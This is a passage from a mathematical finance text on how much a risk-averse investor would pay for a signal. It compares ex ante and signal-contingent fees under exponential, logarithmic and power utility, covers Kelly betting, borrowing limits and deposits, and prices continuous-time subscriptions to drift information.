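The ex ante fee is therefore at most a weighted average of the contingent fees, where the weights include $V_s'$, the value to the investor of an extra unit of cash after each signal. The tangent at $W - \bar c$ gives a lower bound of the same form, with $V_s'(W - \bar c)$ in the weights. In the two-outcome example, the bounds are 1.13 and 1.16, and the plain average of 1.10 is below both.

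The sign therefore depends on whether she pays most when cash is worth most to her, as she does in the two-outcome example. Once she has paid the contingent fee, an extra unit of cash raises her expected utility by 0.102 after a signal of 2, when she can double it for certain but cannot borrow more. It adds 0.073 after a 0 and 0.066 after a 1. The fee is also highest after a 2, at 1.66, followed by 1.50 after a 0 and 0.72 after a 1. If the seller replaces this schedule with a flat 1.10, she saves 0.55 after a 2 and 0.40 after a 0, and pays 0.39 more after a 1. She prefers the flat fee, and would pay up to 1.15, because it saves her money when cash is more valuable to her and charges her extra when it is less valuable.

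The normal example works differently because she can borrow as much as she likes. An unusually high or low signal gives her a very profitable trade, so she expects to be rich and an extra unit of cash matters less to her. If she has paid a flat fee, that unit is worth about half as much to her after a signal of 1.73 as after a signal of 1.10. Under the schedule, she pays a lot in the first case and almost nothing in the second. A flat fee takes less from her after signals that make her rich and more after signals that don't, so she will accept it only if she pays less on average. The two bounds in this example are 2.38 and 4.75.

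It would be tempting to blame the counterexample on the ban on borrowing, but the claim can fail without one. Go back to the investor in the opening example, who can trade the \$100 asset without limits. Suppose the signal is an alarm that sounds 10% of the time. If it sounds, her chance of a rise drops from 60% to 30%, and if it stays silent, the chance edges up to about 63%. The posterior equation gives fees of \$18.45 for the alarm and \$0.25 for silence, which average \$2.07. Her ex ante price is \$2.14. Without the signal she would have held the asset, so the alarm brings the large bill just when that holding looks bad and she feels poorest. The gap is only seven cents, but it has the wrong sign for a lower bound. (With the original signal in that example, right 75% of the time, the posterior fee happens to be about \$14.40 after either reading, and all the averages coincide.)

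The average posterior fee equals the ex ante fee if the investor cares only about expected money and paying the fee does not restrict her trading. An extra unit of cash is then worth the same to her after every signal, so the weights reduce to the probabilities. This corresponds to Frankel and Kamenica's general result that the average value of news, measured signal by signal, equals the expected reduction in the cost of not knowing the state. They suggest averaging the value of past news to estimate the unknown value of an information source. For a risk-averse investor, this works if she averages the gains in utility and then converts the average to money. Brody and Law's flat rate converts each gain to money before averaging.

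### What happens when she can borrow without limit

Brody and Law's other argument against the ex ante equation concerns arbitrage. Suppose that the investor in the two-outcome example can borrow and short without limit. The ex ante fee is then

$$c = \frac{\delta}{a}\Big[\frac{P}{\delta}\ln\frac{1}{0.7} + \Big(1-\frac{P}{\delta}\Big)\ln\frac{1}{0.3}\Big] = 7.20.$$

This fee is more than the 5 she starts with, so she would have to borrow to pay it. Brody and Law object that it is still far too low, since a signal of 0 or 2 allows an unlimited profit. The posterior equation gives the infinite fee they want after either of those signals, and a fee of about 0.81 after a signal of 1.

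But 7.20 is the right price for an unread signal. Exponential utility has a ceiling, since $-e^{-aw}$ approaches zero as wealth grows. Signals of 0 and 2 take her to that ceiling, where she does not care what she paid. Her price balances these cases against the 54% chance that she reads a 1, when a large fee would hurt her.

Under a credit limit, even information that yields a riskless profit can have a moderate ex ante price. In an example from Chau and colleagues, a share starts at 1 and has no expected return, so a risk-averse investor without further information doesn't trade it. Someone offers to tell her now whether it will end above or below about 0.61. The public thinks the two cases equally likely, so she can double her money by trading the share whichever answer she gets. If her portfolio may never fall below zero, she will pay exactly half her wealth, whatever her attitude to risk,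 because doubling the other half restores her original wealth. The posterior equation gives the same price after either answer. Arbitrage is therefore no reason to prefer one equation over the other when her credit is limited.

### The fee can give the signal away

Jaimungal and Shi, who study an investor subscribing to a stream of signals, assume that the subscription rate does not depend on the signal. They point out that otherwise the rate would reveal the signal, and the investor would ask for the price and not buy.

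In the two-outcome example, the quoted fee fully reveals the signal. The three fees are all different, so an investor who hears a quote of 1.66 knows that the signal is 2. She can decline, put her whole 5 into the asset and end with 10. In the normal example, the fee reveals only part of the signal, because it depends on how far the signal is from 1.053 but not on the direction. A quote of 5.49 means that the signal is either 1.73 or 0.37, with probabilities of about 54% and 46%, so she learns that the signal is important but little about which way to trade.

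Babaioff, Kleinberg and Paes Leme (2012), in *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information*, describe the same leak for a seller who puts the information in a sealed envelope. If she sets the price after looking inside, the buyer learns something from the price without opening the envelope. They distinguish this from *pricing outcomes*, in which the seller publishes an amount for each possible signal before anybody knows the signal, then reveals it and charges the listed amount. Under *pricing mappings*, the buyer pays a fixed amount and then sees the signal.

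Brody and Law's schedule prices outcomes. They say the client can agree to the price structure before the purchase and then pay whatever it lists for the value the provider produces. The client learns nothing from the list, since it is the same whatever the signal turns out to be. By the time she receives a bill for 1.66, she has already bought the signal. Provided she pays the bill, this answers Jaimungal and Shi's objection.

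Once the investor has read the signal, she is better off not paying for it. After a 0, for instance, she ends with 3.68 if she pays the 1.50 she owes and 5.26 if she doesn't. Babaioff and colleagues therefore distinguish committed buyers, who see the arrangement through, from uncommitted ones, who may leave as soon as that suits them. An uncommitted buyer would read the signal and leave without paying. An enforceable contract might hold her to the terms, or she might keep to them because she may need the seller again.

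Otherwise the seller can ask for a deposit. Chen, Xu and Zheng (2019) describe this procedure in *Selling Information Through Consulting* and credit it to Babaioff and colleagues. The buyer hands over a large sum, and the seller reveals the information and returns the deposit minus the fee. In the two-outcome example, a deposit of 1.66 is enough. The buyer gets back 0.16 if the signal is 0, 0.94 if it is 1, and nothing if it is 2. The refund has to arrive with the signal because she wants to invest it after a 1.

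Deposits are less practical when fees vary widely. In the normal example, no deposit covers every possible fee, because the fee grows with the square of the signal's distance from 1.053. About 15% of the time, the fee would exceed the 10 she started with. Chen and colleagues cite a more extreme case from the earlier paper, in which the buyer's payoffs lie between 0 and 5. The seller's best mechanism takes a deposit of 25,004 and then returns either nothing or 50,000, for an expected revenue of no more than 2. Chen and colleagues' own mechanisms limit what each side can pay. When the buyer's and the seller's information are correlated, the best mechanism takes the buyer's whole budget as a deposit and then returns either nothing or the deposit plus the seller's entire budget. A very risk-averse buyer would dislike that gamble, but their model values money linearly and so ignores risk aversion.

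Both papers also assume that the seller reports the signal honestly. Under the schedule in the two-outcome example, a seller who observes a 1 can report a 2 and collect 1.66 instead of 0.72. The buyer puts everything into the asset either way, and she can prove the lie only if the asset turns out worthless, which happens 22% of the time. With a flat fee of 1.15, the seller would earn nothing extra by lying.

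## Adjusting for wealth, other utility functions and trading limits

Under constant absolute risk aversion, a student with \$1,000 and a fund with \$1 billion pay the same for a signal if they share the same $a$. We would expect the fund to pay more, since it can trade on a larger scale. Under logarithmic utility, $U(w) = \ln w$, a wealthier investor does pay more, and the price formula is as simple as the one for exponential utility.

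### Logarithmic utility

The result comes from communication theory. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler whose private wire carries the results of baseball games before anyone else hears them. The teams are evenly matched, so the gambler can bet at even money. The wire is noisy and reports the right winner with probability $q$.

If she stakes a fraction $f$ of her wealth on the reported winner, her wealth is multiplied by $1+f$ when the wire is right and by $1-f$ when it is wrong. The signal therefore adds

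$$q\ln(1+f) + (1-q)\ln(1-f)$$

to her expected log wealth. This is largest at $f = 2q-1$, where it equals

$$I = \ln 2 + q\ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

The first term is her uncertainty about the game before she hears from the wire, and the other two subtract what remains afterwards. $I$ is thus the mutual information between the wire and the result, in nats. Without the wire, an even-money bet on an even match offers her nothing, so she keeps $W$. The indifference equation is $\ln(W-c) + I = \ln W$, and

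$$c = W\big(1 - e^{-I}\big).$$

A signal that is right 75% of the time carries 0.131 nats of information. The investor bets half her wealth on it and will pay up to 12.3% of her wealth for it. A signal that is right 60% of the time carries 0.020 nats and is worth 2.0% of her wealth, while a perfect signal is worth 50%.

Kelly used the logarithm because of how repeated bets compound, not to describe anyone's attitude to money. When a gambler reinvests her winnings, each bet multiplies her wealth, so the logarithms add up and the law of large numbers applies to them. Staking everything every time would maximise her expected wealth, but she would eventually go broke with probability one. For someone who bets repeatedly, 12.3% is therefore also the fee per game that would reduce her long-run growth rate to zero. This reasoning fails if she can't reinvest. In Kelly's example, a gambler whose wife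 allows him one dollar a week should maximise his expected winnings.

The formula also holds when she would bet without the signal. Kelly shows that if the odds differ from her prior and the bookmaker keeps no margin, the signal still adds $I$ to her growth rate. The investor in the opening example, with her 60% prior and \$100 asset, would pay 11.8% of her wealth if her utility were logarithmic. The price she would pay for the signal then depends on her prior and not on the asset's price, while the reverse is true with exponential utility.

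The formula does not hold when a bookmaker takes a margin. If a winning dollar returns \$1.80 instead of \$2, the 75% signal is worth 7.8% of her wealth. A 55% signal is worth nothing, because a dollar staked on it returns 99 cents on average. Commissions and bid-ask spreads have the same effect in financial markets.

### The price for giving the signal up

Suppose that she already owns the signal and someone offers to buy it from her. The least she would accept is the sum $c'$ that solves $u_0(W + c') = u_1(W)$. With logarithmic utility this gives

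$$c' = W\big(e^{I} - 1\big),$$

or 14.0% of her wealth for the 75% signal. With \$1,000, she would pay at most \$123 for the signal but would want at least \$140 to part with it.

This gap can arise even if the investor has no psychological attachment to what she owns. If her selling price at wealth $W$ is $c'$, she is equally well off with wealth $W$ and the signal or with wealth $W + c'$ and no signal. An investor with wealth $W + c'$ and no signal would therefore pay up to $c'$ for it. So for any utility function, the selling price at wealth $W$ equals the buying price at wealth $W + c'$. Under constant absolute risk aversion, the buying price does not vary with wealth, so the buying and selling prices are equal.

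The two prices can still rank signals in the same order, as they do for Kelly's gambler, because both rise with $I$. *Ordinal Equivalence of Buying and Selling Prices for Information* (2025) corrects an earlier claim that only linear or exponential utility can produce this agreement. The claim is true if the two rankings have to agree in every decision problem the investor might face, but the gambler is a counterexample within a single problem.

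### Power utility and wealth

Logarithmic utility belongs to the family $U(w) = w^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is *relative risk aversion*, or absolute risk aversion multiplied by wealth. The logarithm is the case $\gamma = 1$. Investors in this family stake the same fraction of their wealth on a given bet however rich they are. Having the signal is therefore equivalent to multiplying their wealth by some constant $K$. The indifference equation becomes $(W-c)K = W$, so the price $c$ is proportional to wealth $W$. Chau and colleagues prove the same proportionality for continuous trading when the investor has no credit line.

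The case $\gamma = 2$ has a neat solution for the even-money bet. Her best stake satisfies $(1+f)/(1-f) = \sqrt{q/(1-q)}$, and substituting it gives

$$-\frac{1}{W-c}\Big(\tfrac12 + \sqrt{q(1-q)}\Big) = -\frac1W, \qquad c = W\Big(\tfrac12 - \sqrt{q(1-q)}\Big).$$

For a signal that is right 75% of the time, the family looks like this:

| Relative risk aversion | Share of wealth staked | Most she would pay | Least she would accept |
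|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 50% | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 27% | 6.7% | 7.2% |
| 5 | 11% | 2.8% | 2.9% |

The exponential formula is a fair approximation if we set $a = \gamma/W$. It gives 14.4%, 7.2% and 2.9% of wealth for the last three rows. The error is small when the fee is a small share of wealth, because paying such a fee hardly changes how she invests.

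Wealth matters a lot when a weak signal is sold at a flat fee. With $\gamma = 2$, a signal that is right 55% of the time is worth 0.25% of wealth, which is \$125 to someone with \$50,000 and about \$2,400 to someone with \$950,000. Cabrales and colleagues use roughly these wealth levels for the median American and the top tenth, and conclude that only the richer person would buy such a signal for \$1,000.

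Wealth also drops out of the price if the investor scores each portfolio by its expected return minus a multiple of its variance, as in *Information pricing for portfolio optimization* (Banek and Kulikowski, 2003). Her cash is only an added term in the best score, so it cancels when she compares her scores with and without the signal. Unlike an investor with exponential utility, she doesn't mind that her score varies from signal to signal. In the normal example, she would pay 4.80, compared with 3.29 for an investor with exponential utility and matching risk aversion.

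### Do more risk-averse investors always pay less?

In the table above, higher risk aversion always lowers the price. The earlier proof of this assumed that the investor would take no risk without the signal. If she would take some risk without it, higher risk aversion can raise the price. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, remarks that counterexamples have often disproved general claims about what drives the value of information.

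Cabrales and colleagues give an example in which an investor can put at most \$1 into a venture with a 90% chance of a \$10 profit and a 10% chance of losing the dollar. She can pay 50 cents to learn the outcome before investing. A risk-neutral investor refuses, because the information saves her a dollar one time in ten and so is worth 10 cents. An investor whose utility is $\sqrt{1+x}$, where $x$ is her profit, would pay up to 51 cents, because losing the dollar would take her utility to its minimum, where an extra cent raises it most.

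Decision analysts have found conditions that rule this out. *The Effect of Risk Aversion on the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (1985) shows that for projects with zero or negative expected profit, a risk-neutral person will pay at least as much for perfect information as a risk-averse one. *Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information* (2013) compares two investors who would both reject a project without the information. Here the bolder investor can copy the cautious one's plan, as before, so she will pay at least as much for the information.

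The investor who could hold one unit of the \$100 asset or none shows both effects. Her price for the 75% signal at first rises with risk aversion, because she pays mainly for a warning not to hold the unit. It peaks at \$5.20 at about $a = 0.02$, where, without the signal, she is indifferent between holding the unit and not. Above that, she pays for a reason to buy, which is worth less to her the more she dislikes the risk, so her price falls to \$4.29 at $a = 0.03$ and \$2.39 at $a = 0.05$. Above about $a = 0.075$ it is zero, because she would refuse the unit even after a favourable signal.

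### Ranking signals for different investors

The price of a signal depends on the investor's preferences and opportunities, but some signals are better than others for everyone. In 1953, the statistician David Blackwell defined one signal as more informative than another if we can produce the second from the first by adding random errors. Everyone then prefers the first signal, whatever decision they face. Most pairs of signals can't be ranked this way.

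*Entropy and the value of information for investors* (Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano, working paper 2011, published 2013) ranks all signals by restricting the set of investors and investments. The investors are *ruin-averse*, meaning that they refuse any chance of ending with nothing, however small. Their relative risk aversion is also assumed not to fall with wealth, and under that assumption ruin aversion is equivalent to relative risk aversion of at least 1 at every wealth level. No available investment has a positive expected return under the prior. One signal ranks above another if, at any fee where all such investors reject the first, they all reject the second too.

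This ranking is the same as the ranking by mutual information. The logarithmic investor is the least risk-averse in the class, and she pays the most when she can make any bet that is fair under the prior. The highest price anyone in the class would pay is therefore $W(1 - e^{-I})$, which increases with $I$. For the 75% signal, this price is 12.3% of wealth. The investor in the table who would pay 20% has $\gamma = 0.5$ and is not ruin-averse.

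A ranking by the highest price anyone would pay can mislead a particular investor. The working paper gives an example, restated here in terms of interest rates. Rates are equally likely to fall, stay the same or rise. Signal A reveals whether they will rise. Signal B distinguishes a fall from a rise perfectly, but when rates will stay the same, it points to a fall 10% of the time and a rise 90%.

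| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.637 | 0.549 |
| Logarithmic investor who can bet on all three outcomes | 47% of wealth | 42% of wealth |
| Logarithmic investor who can bet only on whether rates fall | 16% of wealth | 41% of wealth |

Signal A ranks higher, but an investor whose only fair bet is on a fall would pay more than twice as much for B. Cabrales and colleagues write that A is more valuable to every investor in their class, in every investment problem they allow. Their theorem does not imply this, and the last row is a counterexample.

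The ranking also depends on the prior, as any ranking of this kind provably must. It compares only investors with equal wealth, unless fees are set as a share of wealth. It also excludes anyone who would hold risky assets without the signal, which means most actual investors.

Their later index, the normalised value, allows for differences in wealth. It is the $a$ at which an investor with exponential utility is just willing to buy, as we saw, and solving for the fee instead gives

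$$c = -\frac1a \ln \sum_s p_s\, e^{-D_s},$$

where $p_s$ is the probability of signal $s$ and $D_s$ is the average, under the prior, of the logarithm of the ratio of prior to posterior. For the 75% signal, $D_s$ is 0.144 after either reading, so the price is $0.144/a$, in line with the opening example.

Cabrales and colleagues use this to estimate what people might pay for a forecast of whether there will be a recession. They assume $a$ is between 0.0000018 and 0.0005 per dollar for a large part of the population in rich countries. If the forecast is right 80% of the time, everyone in this range would buy it for \$450, and nobody would buy it for more than \$123,000. If it is right 55% of the time, the limits are \$10 and \$2,750. The ranges are wide because risk aversion per dollar varies greatly with wealth. The figures also assume that buyers can make very large trades.

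The two rankings can disagree. Suppose signal A is now wrong 1% of the time, and B mistakes a fall for a rise, or the reverse, only 0.01% of the time. A still has more mutual information, and the logarithmic investor would pay 44% of her wealth for A and 42% for B. But the exponential price is $1.35/a$ for A and $2.71/a$ for B. An investor with exponential utility and unlimited credit makes enormous bets against an outcome that a signal has almost ruled out, and B almost rules one out whichever reading she gets. The logarithmic investor never risks more than her wealth, so she gains little from removing the last fraction of a percent of doubt.

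### Limits on borrowing and short selling

Even an investor with logarithmic utility can need to borrow a lot to make a signal worth its full price to her. An asset that costs \$100 and ends at \$120 or \$80 gains or loses only a fifth of its price, so to risk half her wealth she has to hold two and a half times her wealth in the asset. If she starts from even odds and can neither borrow nor sell short, her price for the 75% signal falls from 12.3% of her wealth to 4.0%.

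Brody and Law study these limits in their normal example, where the investor starts with wealth of 10. They plot the signal-contingent price with borrowing capped at zero, half, one, two and five times her wealth. They find that prices at the highest cap are already the same as with unlimited borrowing.

The next table gives the fees, assuming the cap applies both to the cash she borrows and to the value of the units she sells short. The low and high signals are one standard deviation below and above the mean. The last column gives the ex ante price.

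| Cap, as a multiple of wealth | Fee after a low signal | Fee after a high signal | Price of the unread signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 1.74 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 2.73 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 2.71 | 3.60 | 2.23 |
| 2 | 3.84 | 4.89 | 2.88 |
| 5 | 4.07 | 5.49 | 3.28 |
| None | 4.07 | 5.49 | 3.29 |

Without credit, the signal loses almost three quarters of its value to the investor, and a credit line equal to her wealth recovers more than half of that loss.

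Brody and Law also report that when she can neither borrow nor sell short, she will pay much more for very bad news than for very good news. They reason that a normally distributed asset can lose any amount, so she would give up all her wealth to escape a large enough loss. After good news, she has to keep some money to invest, so the fee for good news levels off at about 7.6 in this example.

This is correct but has little practical importance. The table shows that for ordinary signals, good news is worth more at every cap. With no borrowing or short selling, bad news is worth more only when the signal is more than about 7.6 standard deviations from its mean. After bad news that extreme, the investor expects the asset to be worth about minus 1.3. A share cannot fall below zero, so the worst possible news about one could save her only the 2.4 she spends on it when she has no signal, which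 is less than the best possible news is worth.

Brody and Law found that a larger quantity of information can be worth less even without trading limits, but the limits give a clearer example. If the prior mean is lowered from 1.1 to 1.0, below the asset's price plus interest, an investor who cannot sell short holds none of the asset. A signal of 0 lowers her estimate to 0.5 and provides 0.72 nats of information, but it is worth nothing because she was not going to buy the asset anyway. A signal of 1.2 provides only 0.12 nats, but it leads her to buy 4.7 units and is worth 0.11.

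In *Utility Maximization and Indifference Value under Risk and Information Constraints*, the investor has to keep a measure of her expected losses below a benchmark, and she calculates it with the information she has. Unlike a limit on borrowing, this limit can let her hold more of the asset when a signal makes the outcome less uncertain, which is a further reason to pay for the signal. A large investor is also limited by the effect of her own orders on the price.

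### Signals that guarantee a profit

Kelly's perfect wire is worth half the gambler's wealth because it rules out one of two equally likely outcomes. The news about a share's final level in the earlier example from Chau and colleagues was also worth half the investor's wealth, for the same reason.

When the outcomes are not equally likely, the price again depends on preferences. Suppose the share has no expected return and ends above the level with probability $r$. Chau and colleagues show that, without credit, every risk-averse investor would pay a fraction of her wealth between $r$ and $1-r$. With $r = 25\%$, the limits are 25% and 75%. The logarithmic investor would pay 43%, which is Kelly's formula with $I$ equal to the whole uncertainty about the answer, and an investor with $\gamma = 0.5$ would pay 46%.

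A credit line raises these prices. In Chau and colleagues' model, the investor can be in debt by up to $k$ while she trades but has to repay it all by the end, whatever happens. If the signal does not allow a riskless profit, the credit line is useless to her, because she could not be certain of repaying. If it does, she can use the credit to make a larger riskless trade. In the case of two equally likely outcomes, she starts with $W - c$, adds $k$, doubles the total and repays $k$. She ends with her original wealth if

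$$2(W - c + k) - k = W, \qquad c = \frac{W + k}{2}.$$

With \$1,000 and no credit, she would pay \$500. A credit line of \$1,000 raises that to \$1,000, and one of \$3,000 raises it to \$2,000, twice what she owns.

The price stays finite because her credit is limited and each dollar she commits can only double. Chau and colleagues' general condition is that the signal must not allow *unbounded profit with bounded risk*, meaning unlimited profits from a position with limited possible loss. A signal can satisfy this condition and still guarantee a profit. Without credit, she can never pay more than her wealth. As a signal comes closer to revealing a share's exact final price, its mutual information grows without limit, and the logarithmic investor's fee approaches her entire wealth.

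## Pricing a signal that arrives over time

In most of the examples so far, an investor who declines the signal chooses one position and waits. If she can trade continuously, she also watches the asset's price, and she can learn from it. When an asset has risen faster than she expected for several years, its average return is probably higher than she thought. A fee for information about returns therefore pays only for what she could not have worked out from prices. (We still assume that no other trader's orders move the price. It is informative here because it depends on the thing the signal measures.)

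### Learning from past prices

The average rate at which a price rises or falls is its *drift*. Nobody observes the drift directly, because each day's price change also contains a random movement that is usually much larger. *Filtering* is a procedure for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy observations that keep arriving. The investor uses her current estimate of the drift to forecast the next price change, then moves the estimate part of the way towards the change that actually occurs. She moves it a lot if she is very unsure of it, but if she is fairly sure, she attributes most of the difference to chance. When the drift itself can change, old observations go out of date, so she never becomes certain.

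Filtering is Bayes' rule applied repeatedly. With normal distributions, the size of a surprise affects the investor's estimate but not her uncertainty about it, as in the one-period case. She can therefore calculate today how uncertain she will be at any future date.

An investor learns about a stock's drift very slowly from prices. Gabih, Kondakji and Wunderlich (2023), in *Power Utility Maximization with Expert Opinions at Fixed Arrival Times*, say it is almost impossible to estimate drift reasonably precisely from past prices alone. If a stock has a constant drift and a volatility of 20% a year, the standard error of her estimate is still 4 percentage points after 25 years of prices. Gabih and colleagues also describe an analyst who is 90% confident that the average return is between 6% and 10%. If that confidence is justified, the analyst's standard error is about 1.2 points, and the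 investor would need about 270 years of prices to do as well.

### The price of a subscription

In the continuous-time model of Jaimungal and Shi, the signal is a part of the drift that wanders at random. The asset's price $S_t$ and the signal $Y_t$ follow

$$dS_t = (\mu + Y_t)\,dt + \sigma_z\,dZ_t, \qquad dY_t = \sigma_y\,dZ'_t,$$

where $Z$ and $Z'$ are independent Brownian motions, the continuous-time version of a random walk. Everyone knows the constants and the signal's starting value. A subscriber pays at time 0 and then sees $Y_t$ as it moves, until the horizon $T$. A non-subscriber sees only the asset's price. Both have constant absolute risk aversion, and the interest rate is zero.

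The subscriber holds $(\mu + Y_t)/(a\sigma_z^2)$ units, which is the one-period rule applied to the current drift. She would pay nothing extra to see future values of the signal in advance, because the number of units she wants at each moment depends only on the drift at that moment.

The non-subscriber has to use an estimate $\hat Y_t$. Write $k = \sigma_y/\sigma_z$ for the signal's volatility divided by the asset's. Her filter is

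$$d\hat Y_t = k\tanh(kt)\,\big[\,dS_t - (\mu + \hat Y_t)\,dt\,\big].$$

The square bracket is the surprise in the price. She ignores surprises at first, because she knows where the signal started, and responds to them more as $\tanh(kt)$ rises from 0 towards 1. The variance of her error is $\sigma_y\sigma_z\tanh(kt)$, which levels off once the signal's new movements add uncertainty as fast as prices remove it. For example, with $\sigma_y = 0.1$, $\sigma_z = 0.05$ and $T = 1$, her standard error for the signal at the end of the period is 0.069, compared with 0.100 for someone who ignores prices.

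She also trades more cautiously on her estimate than the subscriber would on the same number. Halfway through the illustration, she holds about 63% as many units as the subscriber would. If she is long and the price falls, she loses money and also lowers her estimate of what she can earn from then on. A smaller position protects her against both happening at once.

With $D = (\mu+Y_0)^2\tanh(kT)/(2\sigma_y\sigma_z)$, the two expected utilities are

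$$\text{subscriber:}\quad -\exp\!\big\{-a(W-c) - D - \tfrac12\ln\cosh(kT)\big\},$$

$$\text{non-subscriber:}\quad -\exp\!\big\{-aW - D - \tfrac12\ln\cosh(kT) + \tfrac14 kT\tanh(kT)\big\}.$$

Setting them equal gives the indifference price,

$$c = \frac{kT}{4a}\tanh(kT).$$

The drift at the start appears only in $D$ and cancels, just as the expected return did in the one-period formula.

An investor who ignored prices and fixed all her trades at the start would have expected utility $-\exp\{-aW - D\}$. She would pay $\tfrac{1}{2a}\ln\cosh(kT)$ for the subscription. The difference between this price and $c$ is the value of what an investor can learn from prices without paying. The values in the next table are multiples of $1/a$.

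| $kT$ | Value to someone who ignores prices | Learned from prices | Subscription price | Share learned from prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 27% |
| 5 | 2.15 | 0.90 | 1.25 | 42% |
| 10 | 4.65 | 2.15 | 2.50 | 46% |

Over a short horizon, the price is close to $k^2T^2/4a$, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples it. Over a long one, it is close to $kT/4a$ and grows in proportion to time. Jaimungal and Shi divide the price by $T$ to get what they call the limiting subscription rate,

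$$\bar c = \frac{k}{4a}\tanh(kT),$$

which can never exceed $k/4a$ per unit of time. In the illustration, $k$ is 2 and $a$ is 0.1, so the subscription is worth 4.82 for the single period and the ceiling is 5.

### Choosing when to subscribe

Now suppose that the seller charges by the day and the investor can start whenever she likes, provided she then subscribes until $T$. Jaimungal and Shi prove that she can do just as well by picking the start date in advance as by watching the market and subscribing when something unusual happens.

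The gain from subscribing depends on how uncertain her estimate is and how much time is left, and she can calculate both at the start. The price history determines her wealth and her current estimate of the drift, but these affect her expected utility in the same way whether she subscribes or not. So nothing she sees while waiting can change her decision about whether or when to subscribe. This depends on exponential utility and on a subscription rate that doesn't move with the market. An investor with logarithmic utility who faces a fixed dollar fee would have a reason to wait, because the signal is worth more dollars to her if she gets richer.

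She is indifferent between all starting dates if the rate at time $t$ is

$$\hat c(t) = \frac{k}{4a}\Big[\tanh(kT) - \frac{\sinh\big(k(T-2t)\big)}{\cosh(kT)}\Big].$$

In the illustration, this rate starts at 0, reaches 3.26 a quarter of the way through, 4.82 at the midpoint and 6.38 at three quarters, and ends at 9.64. It starts at 0 because she already knows the signal's initial value. It rises partly because her error grows and partly because of when the information arrives. Early in the period, an extreme signal means she can expect profitable trades for a long time, so seeing it helps her most when she already expects to be rich and values extra money less. This effect disappears near the end.

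If the seller charges a flat rate of 4.82 instead, the investor waits until the midpoint, when $\hat c(t)$ reaches that rate. She then pays 2.41 for access that is worth 3.33 to her. If she had to choose at time 0 between subscribing for the full period and not subscribing at all, the same rate would take the subscription's whole value of 4.82.

### A signal received once

Amendinger and colleagues study a signal that arrives once, before trading begins. Their market is *complete*, which means that trading can produce any payoff that depends on the price history. They also assume, as Chau and colleagues explain, that prices may make a value of the signal much less likely but never rule it out if it was possible at the start. Under this assumption, the informed investor's market is also complete and offers no riskless profit. After she reads the signal, she faces an ordinary portfolio problem,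 so Amendinger and colleagues can work out the signal's value for the common utility functions. The news that a share will end above a certain level violates the assumption, because the final price shows whether it did. As we have seen, such news allows a riskless profit.

With logarithmic utility and a complete market, the price is Kelly's $W(1 - e^{-I})$, where $I$ is the mutual information between the signal and the whole price path. Let $\ell$ be the probability of a price path given the signal, divided by its probability without the signal. The informed investor can choose her payoff for each price path, and her best final wealth is $\ell$ times what she would have had without the signal. The signal therefore adds $E[\ln \ell] = I$ to her expected log wealth, and paying $W(1 - e^{-I})$ lowers it by the same amount.

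Suppose the signal reveals a stock's constant drift. If the prior for the drift is normal with standard deviation $\omega$ and the stock's volatility is $\sigma$, then $I = \tfrac12\ln(1 + \omega^2T/\sigma^2)$. With a prior standard deviation of 5 percentage points and a volatility of 20%, the investor would pay 3.0% of her wealth to know the drift for one year and 21.6% to know it for ten. These prices allow for what she would learn about the drift from the stock's price if she didn't buy the signal.

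The exponential investor's price for the same signal follows from formulas that Pohlschmidt and Zhu (2026), in *Ex Ante and Scenario-Conditional Value of Information in Dynamic Portfolio Choice*, derive for this market. With a zero interest rate, it is

$$c = \frac{1}{2a}\cdot\frac{\omega^2T}{\sigma^2+\omega^2T}.$$

This price never exceeds $1/2a$, however long the horizon and however uncertain the investor is, because she would eventually learn a constant drift from prices anyway. Jaimungal and Shi's price has no such upper bound because the drift in their model keeps changing.

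*The indifference value of the weak information* (2024) changes the investor's probabilities rather than the flow of observations. It points out that an indifference price can then differ from one security to another, and that the information does not affect some securities at all.

### One reading or a continuing supply

Drift in real markets probably varies, but within limits. Colaneri, Herzel and Nicolosi (2019), in *The value of knowing the market price of risk*, study a stock whose *market price of risk* (its drift minus the interest rate, divided by volatility) fluctuates but is always pulled back towards a long-run average. Their investor has power or logarithmic utility. An expert can sell her the exact value of the market price of risk, either at the start only or throughout.

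The logarithmic case is easy to calculate. Each year without exact readings costs her half the variance of her error in expected log wealth. Suppose that 40% of any deviation from the average disappears per year, measured as a continuous rate, that the market price of risk has a volatility of 0.3 a year, and that its movements are independent of the stock's. An investor who has watched prices for a long time then has an error variance of 0.1. She would pay these shares of her wealth:

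| Horizon | One reading at the start | Continuing readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| 5 years | 5.1% | 22.1% |
| 10 years | 5.1% | 39.3% |

After a few years, the initial reading is of no further use to the investor, because the market price of risk has changed and she is as uncertain about it as if she had never bought the reading. The continuing supply is still worth its fee. Over a single year, though, one reading provides about two thirds of the benefit of the continuing supply.

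Other power utilities are harder. An investor who sees the market price of risk is exposed to its random changes but can't trade it, so her market is incomplete and Amendinger and colleagues' method does not apply directly. The investor who sees only the stock's price has a complete market, because her estimate of the market price of risk changes only when the stock's price does. Colaneri and colleagues also report that a manager who wants to maximise the Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by its standard deviation) should copy the strategy of the partially informed investor, not the fully informed one. A client who judged the expert by the Sharpe ratio might therefore conclude that the information did harm, even though it raised the expected utility she was paying for.

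The value of continuing knowledge also depends on how much the investor can find out for herself. *Portfolio and reinsurance optimization under unknown market price of risk* (2024) finds that this value rises with the horizon and is higher when the market price of risk has a low correlation with what she can observe.

Many real signals, such as quarterly analyst reports, arrive at intervals. In the model of Gabih and colleagues, expert opinions arrive on known dates, and each equals the current drift plus a normally distributed error. Between dates, the investor estimates the drift by filtering prices. On each date, she also makes a Bayesian update on the new opinion, which reduces her uncertainty. The uncertainty then grows again as the drift changes. Gabih and colleagues solve the investor's problem backwards from the final date, one interval at a time, and use the solution to put a monetary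 value on the opinions.

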